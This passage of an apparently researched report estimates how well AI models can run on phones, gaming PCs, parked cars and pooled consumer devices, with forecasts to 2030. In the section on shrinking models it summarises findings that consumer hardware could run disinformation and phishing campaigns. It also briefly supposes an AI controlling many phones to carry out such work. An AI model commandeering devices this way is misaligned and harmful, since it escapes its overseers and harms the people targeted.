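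With no limit on size, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Having to fit on a gaming card therefore adds roughly seven months to the lag.

By the same comparison, a model that fits on a phone lags the frontier by about two years. Gemma 4 E4B scores 58.6% on GPQA Diamond, a score that frontier models passed in September 2024, and 69.4% on MMLU-Pro, a score that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed in February 2024. It is therefore 19 months behind on science questions and 25 months behind on general knowledge.

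### Answering one question at a time

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and Together AI, is the largest study of how well small models handle everyday requests. The researchers ran more than 20 models on 8 kinds of accelerator, using about 500,000 ChatGPT prompts from real users, 500,000 reasoning questions in subjects like mathematics and physics, and nearly 40,000 questions from two standard tests. They counted a small model as successful when its answer was at least as good as a frontier model's.

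For 88.7% of the queries, at least one of the small models succeeded. The success rate was above 90% for creative tasks, such as those in arts and media, but 68% in technical fields such as architecture and engineering. The best single small model of 2023 matched frontier models on 23.2% of the queries. That share rose to 48.7% for the best one of 2024 and to 71.3% a year later.

The 71.3% figure is the better guide to what one device can do, because a user would get 88.7% only by having all the models available and always picking the right one. Even the lower figure may require a machine that few people own. The study counts a model as local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters, whatever its total size, so gpt-oss-120b qualifies even though it takes up about 60 GB. The slowest hardware in the study reads memory at 546 GB a second, about nine times as fast as a good phone.

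The researchers also divided each model's accuracy by the power the hardware drew. This ratio rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Data-center chips still achieved at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips running the same model.

Small models could therefore take over much of the simple work that data centers do, even if they cannot do difficult work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculate that sending every query to the smallest model able to answer it would cut total energy use by 80% and computing by 77%. If the software choosing the model were right 80% of the time, the energy saving would still be 64%. Data centers could then use the freed chips to run more copies of larger models, so edge devices might increase the number of capable instances without running any themselves.

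### Why long tasks are harder

Each query in the study is a single message that contains everything the model needs, and the model answers once. An agent working for several hours has to find information, choose its next action, remember what it has done and act on earlier results, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

If every step has to succeed and each has the same independent chance of doing so, then:

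chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)<sup>number of steps</sup>

A model that gets 95% of steps right finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, those chances rise to 82% and 37%. So two models can seem almost equally good at single questions while only one is useful for long tasks.

Real agents do better than the formula predicts when they notice and correct their mistakes, though stronger models tend to be better at noticing them. The 71.3% also cannot serve as the chance of success at each step, because it measures how often a small model matches a frontier model. Both may do well on an easy request, such as a dinner suggestion.

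Even frontier models with high scores can fall short on real tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial in which the organization gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index.

### Agents that run entirely on a phone

A phone agent reads the screen, decides where to tap or what to type, and repeats this until the task is finished. Most agents send each screen to a model in a data center. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (Dong and Jiang, 2026) describes DroidPrefill, an agent that runs entirely on a phone. Dong, Jiang and two colleagues tested it on a Xiaomi 17, a flagship phone, with a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

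An ordinary agent writes out its reasoning and then its next action at each step, which suits phones badly because they generate text much more slowly than they process input. With Qualcomm's software, the Xiaomi's NPU processed 1,473 input tokens a second but generated only 17.9, a ratio of about 82 to 1.

DroidPrefill avoids most text generation. Its software lists the actions available on the current screen and labels them A, B, C and so on. After the model reads the list, the software checks which letter has the highest probability of coming next. If that probability is far enough above the others, the phone performs the action immediately. Otherwise the model writes a short note about what remains to be done and then chooses. It generates other text only when the action requires it, such as typing a search term.

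The researchers used AndroidWorld, a set of everyday tasks in Android apps. The apps ran in a simulated phone on a PC, while the agent ran entirely on the Xiaomi. The table compares DroidPrefill with an ordinary text-based agent that used the same model and the open-source program llama.cpp.

| Agent | Easy tasks completed | Medium and hard tasks completed | Tokens written per step | Time per step |
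|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 13.1% | 5.5% | 249 | 34.8 seconds |
| DroidPrefill | 37.7% | 7.3% | 33 | 5.2 seconds |

The better software nearly tripled the success rate on easy tasks and cut the waiting time by 85%, but it barely helped with harder tasks. Dong and Jiang attribute this to the small model's limited ability to reason and plan. They did not train the model specifically for these tasks, so training might improve its results. Still, a model that fails more than nine in ten of the harder phone tasks is far from able to do hours of office work.

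Giving the model screenshots did not help. Processing one at full resolution took more than 80 seconds. Shrinking the image reduced that to a few seconds but removed details the model needed to find where to tap. With Qualcomm's software, DroidPrefill completed only 23.0% of easy tasks, possibly because that software also rounds the intermediate values of the calculation.

Frontier models do much longer computer-use tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The two tests are too different to compare scores directly, but OSWorld 2.0 is closer to the kind of work a capable instance must do.

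### How fast models are shrinking

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge fell about tenfold in a year. Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examined more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. To estimate the size needed for a given average at each date, he took the 25th percentile of the sizes of all models that had reached it.

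The survey covers modest abilities. The highest average on the leaderboard was 52%, and the newest of the Llama models that Puri analyzed separately dates from December 2024. All six tests use standalone questions. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have overfitted models to such tests, which raises scores more than usefulness.

More recently, Gemma 4 E2B beat Gemma 3 27B, released a year earlier, on LiveCodeBench (44.0% to 29.1%) and narrowly on GPQA Diamond (43.4% to 42.4%). Its file is one sixth the size of Gemma 3 27B's, which takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits. But E2B scored lower on MMLU-Pro (60.0% to 67.6%), which tests broad knowledge. Google tested Gemma 3 without a reasoning phase before each answer, so some of Gemma 4's advantage probably comes from writing more tokens, which saves memory but takes more time and energy.

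Falling prices are weaker evidence that models are shrinking. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and competition between companies, neither of which reduces the memory a model needs. The study also notes that much of the progress at the frontier came from models that cost more to run.

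Some harmful uses do not need a model that can work for hours. Puri estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modeled on real cases, and found that consumer hardware could run nearly all of them. He cites a study in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. His estimates assume that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for each campaign, which he acknowledges is not fully proven. A group or an AI that controlled many phones could give them the short, repetitive tasks in such campaigns and leave the planning to a larger model elsewhere.

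### Forecasts for 2030

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, describes what depends on whether models can shrink further. If only large models have advanced abilities, he writes, a few companies or countries will dominate, and protecting the models from theft becomes crucial. If small models also have advanced abilities, those abilities will spread widely, including to cybercriminals.

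Saagar Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* estimates when a model as good as Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from mid-2026, will fit on an ordinary MacBook Air. Pateder starts from the rising scores of frontier models on a combined index, assumes that open-weight models follow about four months behind, and adds a slower-rising trend line for models that an average laptop could run.

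Pateder calls his dates conservative because he assumes no improvement in laptops. Given the memory shortage, that assumption may be right. His forecasts are for equal benchmark scores, and he expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months. A benchmark match in early 2029 would then mean a practical match between mid-2029 and early 2030.

That would greatly change the number of capable instances. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the current version, describes Fable 5 as able to handle days-long tasks that earlier models could not sustain. If that is accurate, a laptop model that truly equaled Fable 5 would be capable by a fixed standard, though probably not by one that rises as the best models improve.

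In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model from China, would fit on one 32 GB graphics card in a gaming PC by late 2027. He allows 18 months for this and calls the forecast conservative. Epoch's figures support him, since models that fit on one card have recently trailed the best open models by only about seven months.

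The date for laptops and phones depends heavily on how fast models keep shrinking. The time needed is:

years = log(total reduction needed) ÷ log(reduction per year)

Suppose a model with today's best abilities has 1 trillion parameters. A 16 GB laptop can hold about 13 billion, so the model would have to shrink 77-fold to fit. A typical phone in 2030 might hold 6.5 billion, so the model would have to shrink 154-fold. The dates below are counted from the end of 2026.

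| Reduction per year | Fits on a 16 GB laptop | Fits on a typical 2030 phone |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | late 2028 | early 2029 |
| 5-fold | autumn 2029 | early 2030 |
| 3-fold | end of 2030 | mid-2031 |
| 2-fold | early 2033 | early 2034 |

AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models. If those models have 5 trillion parameters, the dates would be about eight months later at a 10-fold yearly reduction and a year and a half later at a 3-fold one.

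Puri's data support the 10-fold rate for easy tests, and the Gemma comparison supports about 6-fold for coding and science questions. At either rate, models that run on laptops would match today's best scores before 2030, in line with Pateder's forecast. But part of the recent gain came from teaching small models to reason before answering. Developers can make that change only once, so later gains may be slower unless they find other changes that help as much.

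### Reasons the shrinking could stall

A small model can store a limited number of facts. In experiments published in 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found that they could store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 4 billion parameters can hold 8 billion bits, or 1 GB, of facts, and one with a trillion parameters can hold 250 times as much. Better training can bring a model closer to this limit but can't raise it. Phone-size models have improved more slowly on MMLU-Pro than on science and coding tests, which fits this explanation.

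Some work doesn't require memorized facts, because the model can search the web or look things up in files. A phone can store the full text of English Wikipedia. Looking things up works well for isolated facts, but less well for the background knowledge an expert uses to decide what to look up. Every document the model reads also takes up space in its KV cache.

The cache is a more immediate problem on phones. At 147 KB per token, the 4-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need nearly 15 GB of cache for 100,000 tokens, more than the memory of most phones. Even short phone tasks use a lot of text. Dong and Jiang measured one standard text-based agent and found that its requests to choose an action averaged 11,400 tokens and its requests to summarize progress averaged 20,700. DroidPrefill reduced its input to about 1,800 tokens per step by leaving out parts of the screen that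 did not affect the choice of action and keeping a short record of earlier steps.

Developers can also design models with smaller caches, for example by limiting most layers to recent text. The cache limit applies to today's common designs, so it is less firm than the limit on facts. A developer building a small model for long tasks would choose a different design.

Long tasks also require many tokens, and phones generate them slowly. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR's one-hour tasks. A warm phone generating 8 tokens a second would take 3.5 to 35 hours to produce that many, while a top gaming card generating 400 tokens a second would take 4 to 42 minutes. A smaller model might need more tokens than GPT-5 to reach the same result, if it could reach it at all.

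However, more reasoning does not always help. Dong and Jiang cite evidence that it improves phone agents only slightly and inconsistently, and DroidPrefill did better than the ordinary agent while generating far fewer tokens. Tapping through an app may need little reasoning at each step, while finding a bug in a large program, which is closer to the work METR tested, usually needs much more.

These limits are tightest on phones. A gaming PC with a 32 GB card can hold several times as many facts and as much text as a phone, and it writes many times faster, so a model with Fable 5's abilities could plausibly run on one before 2030. For an ordinary laptop to run such a model by then, models would have to keep shrinking more than fourfold a year, even if today's best have only 1 trillion parameters, and the gains on short tests would have to carry over to long tasks. For a phone, models would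 have to shrink even faster and do an hour's work with far fewer tokens than GPT-5 used.

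## Cars as inference computers

An electric car can run an AI model for hours without a phone's heat and battery problems. Its battery stores about 75 kilowatt-hours, some 4,000 times as much as a phone's, and its cooling system can handle far more heat than a computer produces. Many recent cars have a powerful computer for assisted driving that is mostly idle while the car is parked, and most private cars are parked for more than 22 hours a day. Tesla designs its own computer, writes the software and can update millions of cars over the internet.

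However, there are still few suitable cars. The driving computers now on the road have a combined peak speed of roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the estimate for phones, PCs and consumer graphics cards.

### Musk's proposal

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, suggested on an earnings call in April 2024 that parked Teslas could run AI models for paying customers (quoted in Stumpf, 2024, *Tesla Wants To Turn Cars Into 'Amazon Web Services' On Wheels*). He imagined a future fleet of 100 million Teslas, each with about a kilowatt of inference computing, for a total of 100 gigawatts. He compared the idea to Amazon's cloud business, which he said began as a way to earn money from computers that Amazon needed only at its busiest times. Car buyers would already have paid for the hardware and might get "a small profit" from its use.

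Musk repeated the figures in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says idling Tesla cars could create massive 100-million-vehicle strong computer*, and added that the cars would already have power and cooling. This is the strongest part of his case because both are major costs for data centers, although power stations would still have to supply the 100 gigawatts.

Tesla's fleet is far short of 100 million cars. About 9 million Teslas have one of the two latest generations of driving computer. On the same call, Musk said that Tesla could be making 3 million cars a year within two years. At that rate, the fleet would take about 30 years to grow from 9 million to 100 million, assuming nobody scrapped any cars.

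### Whether a service has started

In March 2026 Musk went further and described the idea as already working. In a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, he said that "Digital Optimus" runs on every Tesla with the AI4 computer, "so your car can do office work for you when not driving". Digital Optimus is a joint project of Tesla and his AI company xAI to build an AI that operates a computer.

Tesla does not appear to have started any such service by early December 2026. By then it had shown Groktimus, a computer-operating AI from Tesla and SpaceX (which now includes xAI). Groktimus may be the same project under a new name. In its first public demonstration, it played the video game Diablo IV by watching the screen and using a mouse and keyboard, according to kv.by's *Tesla и SpaceX представили ИИ-модель Groktimus*. Office work, such as preparing financial reports, was still only planned. The Korean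 news report *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) mentions doubts in the foreign press about whether the technology has had enough independent checking.

The developers also plan to have xAI's Grok decide what to do and Groktimus carry out the clicks and keystrokes. A car might have room for Groktimus but not for a Grok of the current size. The version that answers drivers' questions in Teslas has 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026). At 4 bits each, these would take up 750 GB, so this version must run in a data center. If cars ran only Groktimus, the number of capable instances would still depend on how many copies of Grok the data centers could run.

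Musk also said in March that Tesla was deploying millions of dedicated Digital Optimus units at its Supercharger stations, where it has about 7 gigawatts of power available, as much as 70 million AI4 computers would use. These units would avoid many of the difficulties with customers' cars, because Tesla would own them and could give them wired connections. But they would be small data centers, and busy stations need much of that power for charging.

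### Tesla's driving computers

Tesla publishes few specifications, so most of the figures below are estimates. The main source is the Tom's Hardware article *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*.

| Computer | Teslas on the road | Memory per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Peak speed per chip | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 | about 4 million | 8 GB | 68 GB/s | 72 TOPS | – |
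| AI4 (Hardware 4) | about 5 million | 16 GB | 224 GB/s | 120–576 TOPS | about 100 W for both chips |
| AI5 | none | 96 GB | 768–1,536 GB/s | 1,700–4,600 TOPS | 250–800 W |
| AI6 (due 2029–30) | none | 144 GB | unknown | about twice AI5 | unknown |

The count of Hardware 3 cars comes from Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026). The AI4 count is an estimate that assumes sales of about 1.7 million cars a year since late 2023, when most new Teslas had AI4. In November 2025, Musk said only that Tesla had put "several million" AI chips into its cars and data centers, according to 24 часа's *Мъск иска „Тесла“ да стане водещ производител на чипове за изкуствен интелект*.

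An AI4 computer has two chips, each with its own 16 GB of memory. Electrek gives the memory bandwidth as 384 GB/s, well above the 224 GB/s in the table. If Electrek's figure covers both chips, each has 192 GB/s, which roughly agrees with the table.

Estimates of AI4's arithmetic speed differ more. Stumpf reports 245 TOPS, based partly on data from a hacker who studies Tesla's hardware, and compares it with 144 for Hardware 3. Since a Hardware 3 chip is rated at 72, both figures must be for two chips. Tom's Hardware estimates 216 to 576 TOPS per chip, based on Musk's remark that Hardware 4 is three to eight times as powerful as Hardware 3. The calculations below use the more cautious figure, 245 TOPS for the whole computer.

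Tom's Hardware estimates that AI5 will reach up to 23,040 TOPS, based on Musk's claim of a 40-fold improvement over AI4. That is probably much too high, because Musk attributed only an eightfold gain to greater computing capability and the rest to optimizing the chip for Tesla's software. Eight times AI4's speed is 1,700 to 4,600 TOPS. This range fits Musk's claim, reported in TecnoAndroid's *Tesla AI5, Musk cambia ancora idea*, that one AI5 can match an Nvidia chip of the H100's generation.

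The memory shortage has affected these plans too. In October 2026 Musk cut AI5's memory from 144 GB to 72 GB, then raised it to 96 GB because Tesla would have been the only customer for the smallest version of the memory. He also cut AI6's memory from 216 GB to 144 GB.

### What happened to the kilowatt

When Musk first proposed using cars for inference, he expected AI5 to be in cars by the end of 2025. He suggested that a fleet of 100 million cars might have an even later generation of hardware. AI5 can draw up to 800 watts, so a kilowatt per car was a reasonable guess for such hardware.

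By April 2026 Musk was giving priority for the AI5 chip to data centers and Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026) reports that he expected cars to get AI5 eventually but saw no rush. When a Tesla owner asked on 22 November when AI5 would appear in new cars, Musk replied, "It's going to Optimus. Cars will remain at AI4," as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving*. He said that AI4 was enough for "superhuman driving". The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, also uses AI4, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip*.

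If each car's computer drew 100 watts, as AI4 does, 100 million cars would supply 10 gigawatts instead of 100 gigawatts. The 5 million AI4 cars now on the road would supply half a gigawatt.

The loss of memory matters more than the loss of power. No AI4 car has enough memory for the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120b. A 96 GB chip could hold it and generate up to 300 tokens a second, even at the low end of the chip's estimated bandwidth.

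Tesla had planned a smaller chip upgrade for cars, with 32 GB of memory per chip, to enter production in mid-2027. Musk later reduced this to 24 GB because of cost and bandwidth limits, according to UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars*. In December, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that he had abandoned the chip, by then called AI4.5. According to CNA's *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory bandwidth issues, The Information reports*, Tesla is now reviewing whether it can adapt AI5 or AI6 for cars and may design versions that use less power, since the current ones could shorten a car's range.

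So Musk's November statement may not last, but it exposes a weakness in the proposal, because the computing power is nearly free only if the car needs the hardware for driving anyway. Teslarati describes a driving model with about 3 billion parameters and a second model, with about 1 billion, that draws the car's surroundings on the screen. Together they take up 4 GB at 8 bits per parameter. If such small models can drive the car, any memory Tesla adds to rent out is an extra cost, and rising component prices have already doubled the cost of the AI4 computer.

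### What an AI4 car could run

The driving software uses both chips while the car is moving, and Musk has said that limited computing power already delays the on-screen view slightly. A parked car could unload most of this software from memory. If 4 GB per chip stays in use, the other 12 GB can hold a model of up to 16 billion parameters, assuming, as before, 4.5 bits per weight and a quarter of the free memory for the cache and buffers.

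The two chips could also share a larger model, with half its layers on each. Little data would have to pass between them for each token, so this should work even over a modest link if Tesla wrote the software. The table shows upper limits for three of Google's Gemma 4 models with short texts, using the earlier bandwidth formula and 224 GB/s per chip.

| Model | Size | Chips per copy | Copies per car | Maximum speed of each copy |
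|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8 GB | 1 | 2 | 33 tokens/s |
| Gemma 4 26B (4B active) | 14.6 GB | 2 | 1 | 100 tokens/s |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.4 GB | 2 | 1 | 13 tokens/s |

An AI4 car could therefore run a much better model than a phone can, and run it all night. Even the largest of the three models would generate tokens faster than the assumed human thinking speed of 8.3 tokens a second. These speeds depend on how well Tesla's chips handle 4-bit weights. Stumpf notes that the cars' existing software uses 8-bit numbers and that it is unclear which other formats the hardware supports efficiently. If the weights had to stay at 8 bits, the 31B model would not fit and the 12B model would need both chips.

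If the 5 million AI4 cars each ran an instance of the 31B model at once, they would write 65 million tokens a second. By Epoch's measure, which is based on METR's tests, one worker is equivalent to 28 to 278 tokens a second, so the cars would be equivalent to between 230,000 and 2.3 million workers. Even the lower figure assumes that a token from this model accomplishes as much as one from GPT-5, and that no cars are moving, offline or otherwise unavailable.

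The cars compare less well with data centers, where batching helps more. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 2,000 tokens of text per stream, one AI4 chip could run 20 streams and generate about 490 tokens a second in total. A car's two chips would reach about 970, compared with 11,000 for an H100. Five million cars would match about 440,000 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity that chip makers will have sold for data centers by the end of 2026.

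### Other makers' cars

Many other cars have comparable computers. Nvidia sells two widely used driving chips, Orin and the newer Thor. According to Electrek, Orin has a memory bandwidth of about 205 GB/s and Thor about 273 GB/s, and Orin has 64 GB of memory, twice as much as a whole AI4 computer. A single Orin with that much memory could hold Gemma 4 31B and generate up to 12 tokens a second.

Several Chinese brands, including Nio, Xpeng and Li Auto, have used Nvidia's Orin driving chip in many of their cars, and Nio and Xpeng have also developed their own chips. Qualcomm makes both driving chips and dashboard chips, and the dashboard chips are closely related to those in phones. For inference, a car with only a dashboard chip is roughly equivalent to a phone that doesn't overheat.

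A small number of cars have far more memory. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, says the most advanced self-driving cars already have over 200 GB, according to Buzzarena's *Tesla veut faire d’Optimus un robot produit en masse*. Such a car could hold a model with over 250 billion parameters if one processor could use all of that memory, but it may be divided among several processors.

Shipment figures for driving chips often include much weaker chips that only keep a car in its lane or brake in an emergency. The table below therefore uses an assumed total of 10 million cars from other makers with a computer comparable to Orin.

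| Cars | Number | Peak speed per car (8-bit) | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Hardware 3 | 4 million | 144 TOPS | 0.3 million |
| Tesla, AI4 | 5 million (4–6 million) | 245 TOPS (245–1,152) | 0.6 million (0.5–3.5 million) |
| Other makers, Orin class or better | 10 million (5–20 million), assumed | 150 TOPS (100–250), assumed | 0.8 million (0.25–2.5 million) |
| Total | 19 million | | 1.7 million (1–6 million) |

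The middle estimate is close to what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. An average car in the table has about 20 times the peak computing speed of an average phone, but there are more than 200 times as many phones. The cars are also split among manufacturers with different chips and software, so no single company could use all of them.

### Objections and replies

Tom's Hardware notes that owners may not want someone else to profit from a car they paid for, and expects that Tesla would have to offer them a clear benefit. Musk's answer is that owners would earn a small profit, which depends on how many streams the car can run at once.

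If the computer, pumps and other electronics draw 200 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them costs 3 cents an hour. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a car running 40 streams of the 8-billion-parameter model does about 17 cents' worth of work an hour, or $1.70 over a ten-hour night. With one stream per chip, it does only 2 cents' worth an hour and loses money. Tesla would also take a share, and nobody would pay H100 prices for work that needs a larger model.

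Battery wear is a smaller concern at AI4's power level. Running at 200 watts for ten hours a night uses 730 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 10 full charges of a 75 kilowatt-hour battery. Driving 12,000 miles takes around 45 charges. At a full kilowatt, the computer would add nearly 50 charges a year, roughly doubling the battery's use. A plugged-in car could largely avoid this by drawing the power from the charger. The extra hours would still age the computer, and Tom's Hardware mentions prolonged heat stress as another likely worry for owners.

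Stumpf's main technical objection is that cars have slower network connections than data centers. Parked cars use home Wi-Fi or a mobile connection, and a Starlink satellite link may upload only 5 to 20 megabits a second. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, replied on the 2024 call that the cars could work through large batches of documents, which would need little data and no instant answers. Text does need little data. A car writing 970 tokens a second produces about 4 kilobytes of text each second, less than 1% of what a 5-megabit link can upload. Downloading a 7 GB model at 100 megabits a second takes about nine minutes, and the car has to do it only once per model. An AI that works from video or large images would need much more data.

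Tesla also wants owners to add their cars to its Robotaxi network during the same idle hours, and Teslarati reports that trials could begin as soon as December 2026. A car that carries passengers all day has no spare computing capacity to rent out until it stops to charge.

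## Splitting one large model across many devices

Devices can pool their memory to run a model that none of them could hold alone. Four Mac Studios linked by cable have run a model with a trillion parameters at about 28 tokens a second, and eleven PCs on a wired network have run one almost as large at about 6 tokens a second. Pooling is much slower over the internet, because each device in the chain adds a network delay to every token. A trillion-parameter model spread over phones in different homes would take about seven seconds to write one token. Gaming PCs in the same region might reach human speed, but nobody appears to have shown this with a model of that size.

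### Splitting by layers and within layers

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes in a list of several thousand numbers, changes them and passes the new list to the next layer. Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, has 66 layers, and each list contains 6,144 numbers, or about 12 KB at 16 bits each.

Layer-wise splitting, also known as pipeline parallelism, gives each device consecutive layers of the model. The first device runs its layers and sends its output to the second, and so on down the chain. The last device picks the next token and sends it back to the first.

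Within-layer splitting, or tensor parallelism, gives each device a slice of every layer. All the devices work on the same layer at once, then must combine their partial results before any can continue. They usually combine results twice per layer, so a 66-layer model needs 132 exchanges for every token.

If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, within-layer splitting adds 6.6 seconds of network time per token, even with two devices. Splitting the same model by layers across two devices needs only two hops per token, which take 0.1 seconds. Systems that run over the internet therefore split by layers. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in practice within-layer splitting works only inside one machine or between closely linked ones.

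The big advantage of within-layer splitting is that the devices read their slices of the weights at the same time, so their memory bandwidths add up. In a layer-wise chain, only one device at a time works on a given token. The chain can hold a bigger model than one device, but it can't generate a single stream any faster than one such device would with enough memory. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, a chain of phones could generate at most 2.4 tokens a second, even with no network delay.

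### A trillion parameters on 131 phones

Mistral Large 4, the open-weight model with 1.05 trillion parameters, takes up 525 GB at 4 bits. If each phone has 4 GB free, holding the model takes:

525 GB ÷ 4 GB ≈ 131 phones

At 50 milliseconds a hop, the delay for one token is:

131 × 0.05 s ≈ 6.6 seconds

This excludes computing time. If the model has 49 billion active parameters, reading them adds about 0.4 seconds, for a total of 7 seconds per token. A 100-word paragraph would take about 15 minutes.

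Even this estimate is optimistic, because it leaves no room for scale factors or the KV cache. With 4.5 bits per weight and a quarter of the free memory reserved for the cache, the chain needs 197 phones and the network delay grows to nearly 10 seconds. Some layers may also be too big for one phone. Inkling's layers average over 7 GB at 4 bits, so two phones would have to share each layer, for example by each holding half of its experts.

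The chain needs fewer devices when each has more memory. The table below gives upper limits for one stream, using the simple 525 GB figure and 49 billion active parameters. One millisecond is a typical delay on a wired local network.

| Devices | Number needed | Tokens a second at 50 ms a hop | Tokens a second at 1 ms a hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones with 4 GB free | 131 | 0.14 | 1.9 |
| 32 GB graphics cards | 17 | 1.2 | 33 |
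| 128 GB desktops | 5 | 2.9 | 11 |

A chain of devices has 120 milliseconds to produce each token if it is to match the assumed human thinking speed of 8.3 tokens a second. That is enough time for only two hops of 50 milliseconds each, or twelve hops of 10 milliseconds each.

### Many requests at once

A chain that serves one request is idle almost all the time. While one phone works on a token, the other 130 wait. They can work on other requests in the meantime, so total output depends on how many requests are going around the chain:

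total tokens a second = requests in the chain ÷ seconds per trip

With 131 simultaneous requests and 7 seconds per trip, the phones generate about 19 tokens a second in total, but each request gets only one token every 7 seconds.

More requests would raise the total further, until some phone or link can't keep up. Each phone takes about 3 milliseconds per token to read its share of the active weights, which would allow about 320 tokens a second. A slow uplink would lower that limit, as explained below. Reaching 320 tokens a second would also require more than 2,000 requests in the chain, and every phone would have to store part of the cache for each of them.

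Nineteen tokens a second is the output of about two people by Epoch's thinking-speed measure. The same 131 phones could generate about 1,800 tokens a second if each ran its own 8-billion-parameter model. Pooling therefore cuts the phones' output by about 99% but allows them to run a much better model.

### What speculative decoding recovers

In a chain, speculative decoding means that one trip through all the devices can produce several tokens, because the main model checks a run of guesses at once. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give a formula for the network delay this saves per token:

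delay saved = (N − 1) × t × (k − 1) ÷ k

N is the number of devices, t is the delay of one link and k is the average number of tokens accepted per trip. If k is 4, the delay per token falls by three quarters. The 131 phones would then generate about one token every 2 seconds, which is still far below human speed.

In tests, speculative decoding made 8-billion-parameter models up to 2.6 times as fast, with about four tokens accepted per trip. But the tests ran on servers with very fast data-center links, so the saving over home connections is predicted from the formula rather than measured.

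Speculation also makes it harder to serve many requests at once over slow connections. Every guess, right or wrong, has to cross every link, so the guesses for a large batch can clog a slow connection. Chen and colleagues tested speculation with 32 simultaneous requests on a chain of three graphics cards. At 45 gigabits a second, it raised total output by 12.5%. At 500 megabits it made almost no difference, and at 250 megabits it cut total output from 95 tokens a second to 75. Someone running a chain over home connections can use speculation to speed up a few requests or use a large batch to raise total output, but will struggle to do both.

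### Tests over the internet

Petals was the first well-known system for running a very large model on volunteers' machines. *Petals* (2022) describes how a user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold all the model's layers. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the system with BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The test used 14 graphics cards in homes and university labs across Europe and North America, with connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits a second, and one user got 0.83 tokens a second.

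In controlled tests, delay mattered much more than link speed for a single stream. On three data-center GPUs, cutting the links from 1,000 to 100 megabits a second lowered BLOOM's speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second. Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds lowered it to 1.23. The effect was larger on a longer chain of ten RTX 3090 gaming cards. When ten users shared that chain at 100 megabits a second, the same added delay cut each user's speed from 1.05 tokens a second to 0.34.

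Later systems are mostly designed to shorten the chain or hide the delay. Parallax (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses as few devices per chain as it can and keeps each chain within one region. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B on five RTX 5090 and two RTX 4090 machines in separate data centers, with public-network delays averaging 10 milliseconds. Parallax completed 0.40 to 0.43 requests a second, up to 3.6 times as many as an earlier system. If an answer averages 300 tokens, that is 120 to 130 tokens a second in total.

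BloomBee, which Chen and colleagues built on Petals, splits each batch into parts so that one part can cross the network while a GPU works on another. It also compresses the data losslessly. Together, these methods raised output by 76% with links slowed to 20 megabits a second. On GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada, BloomBee generated 108 tokens a second with LLaMA-30B, or about 3.4 for each of 32 streams.

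At 4 bits, a 30-billion-parameter model fits on one RTX 5090, which could generate up to about 105 tokens a second for one stream without a network. That is close to those 108 tokens a second, so pooling makes sense only for models that don't fit on one machine.

### Clusters on fast local links

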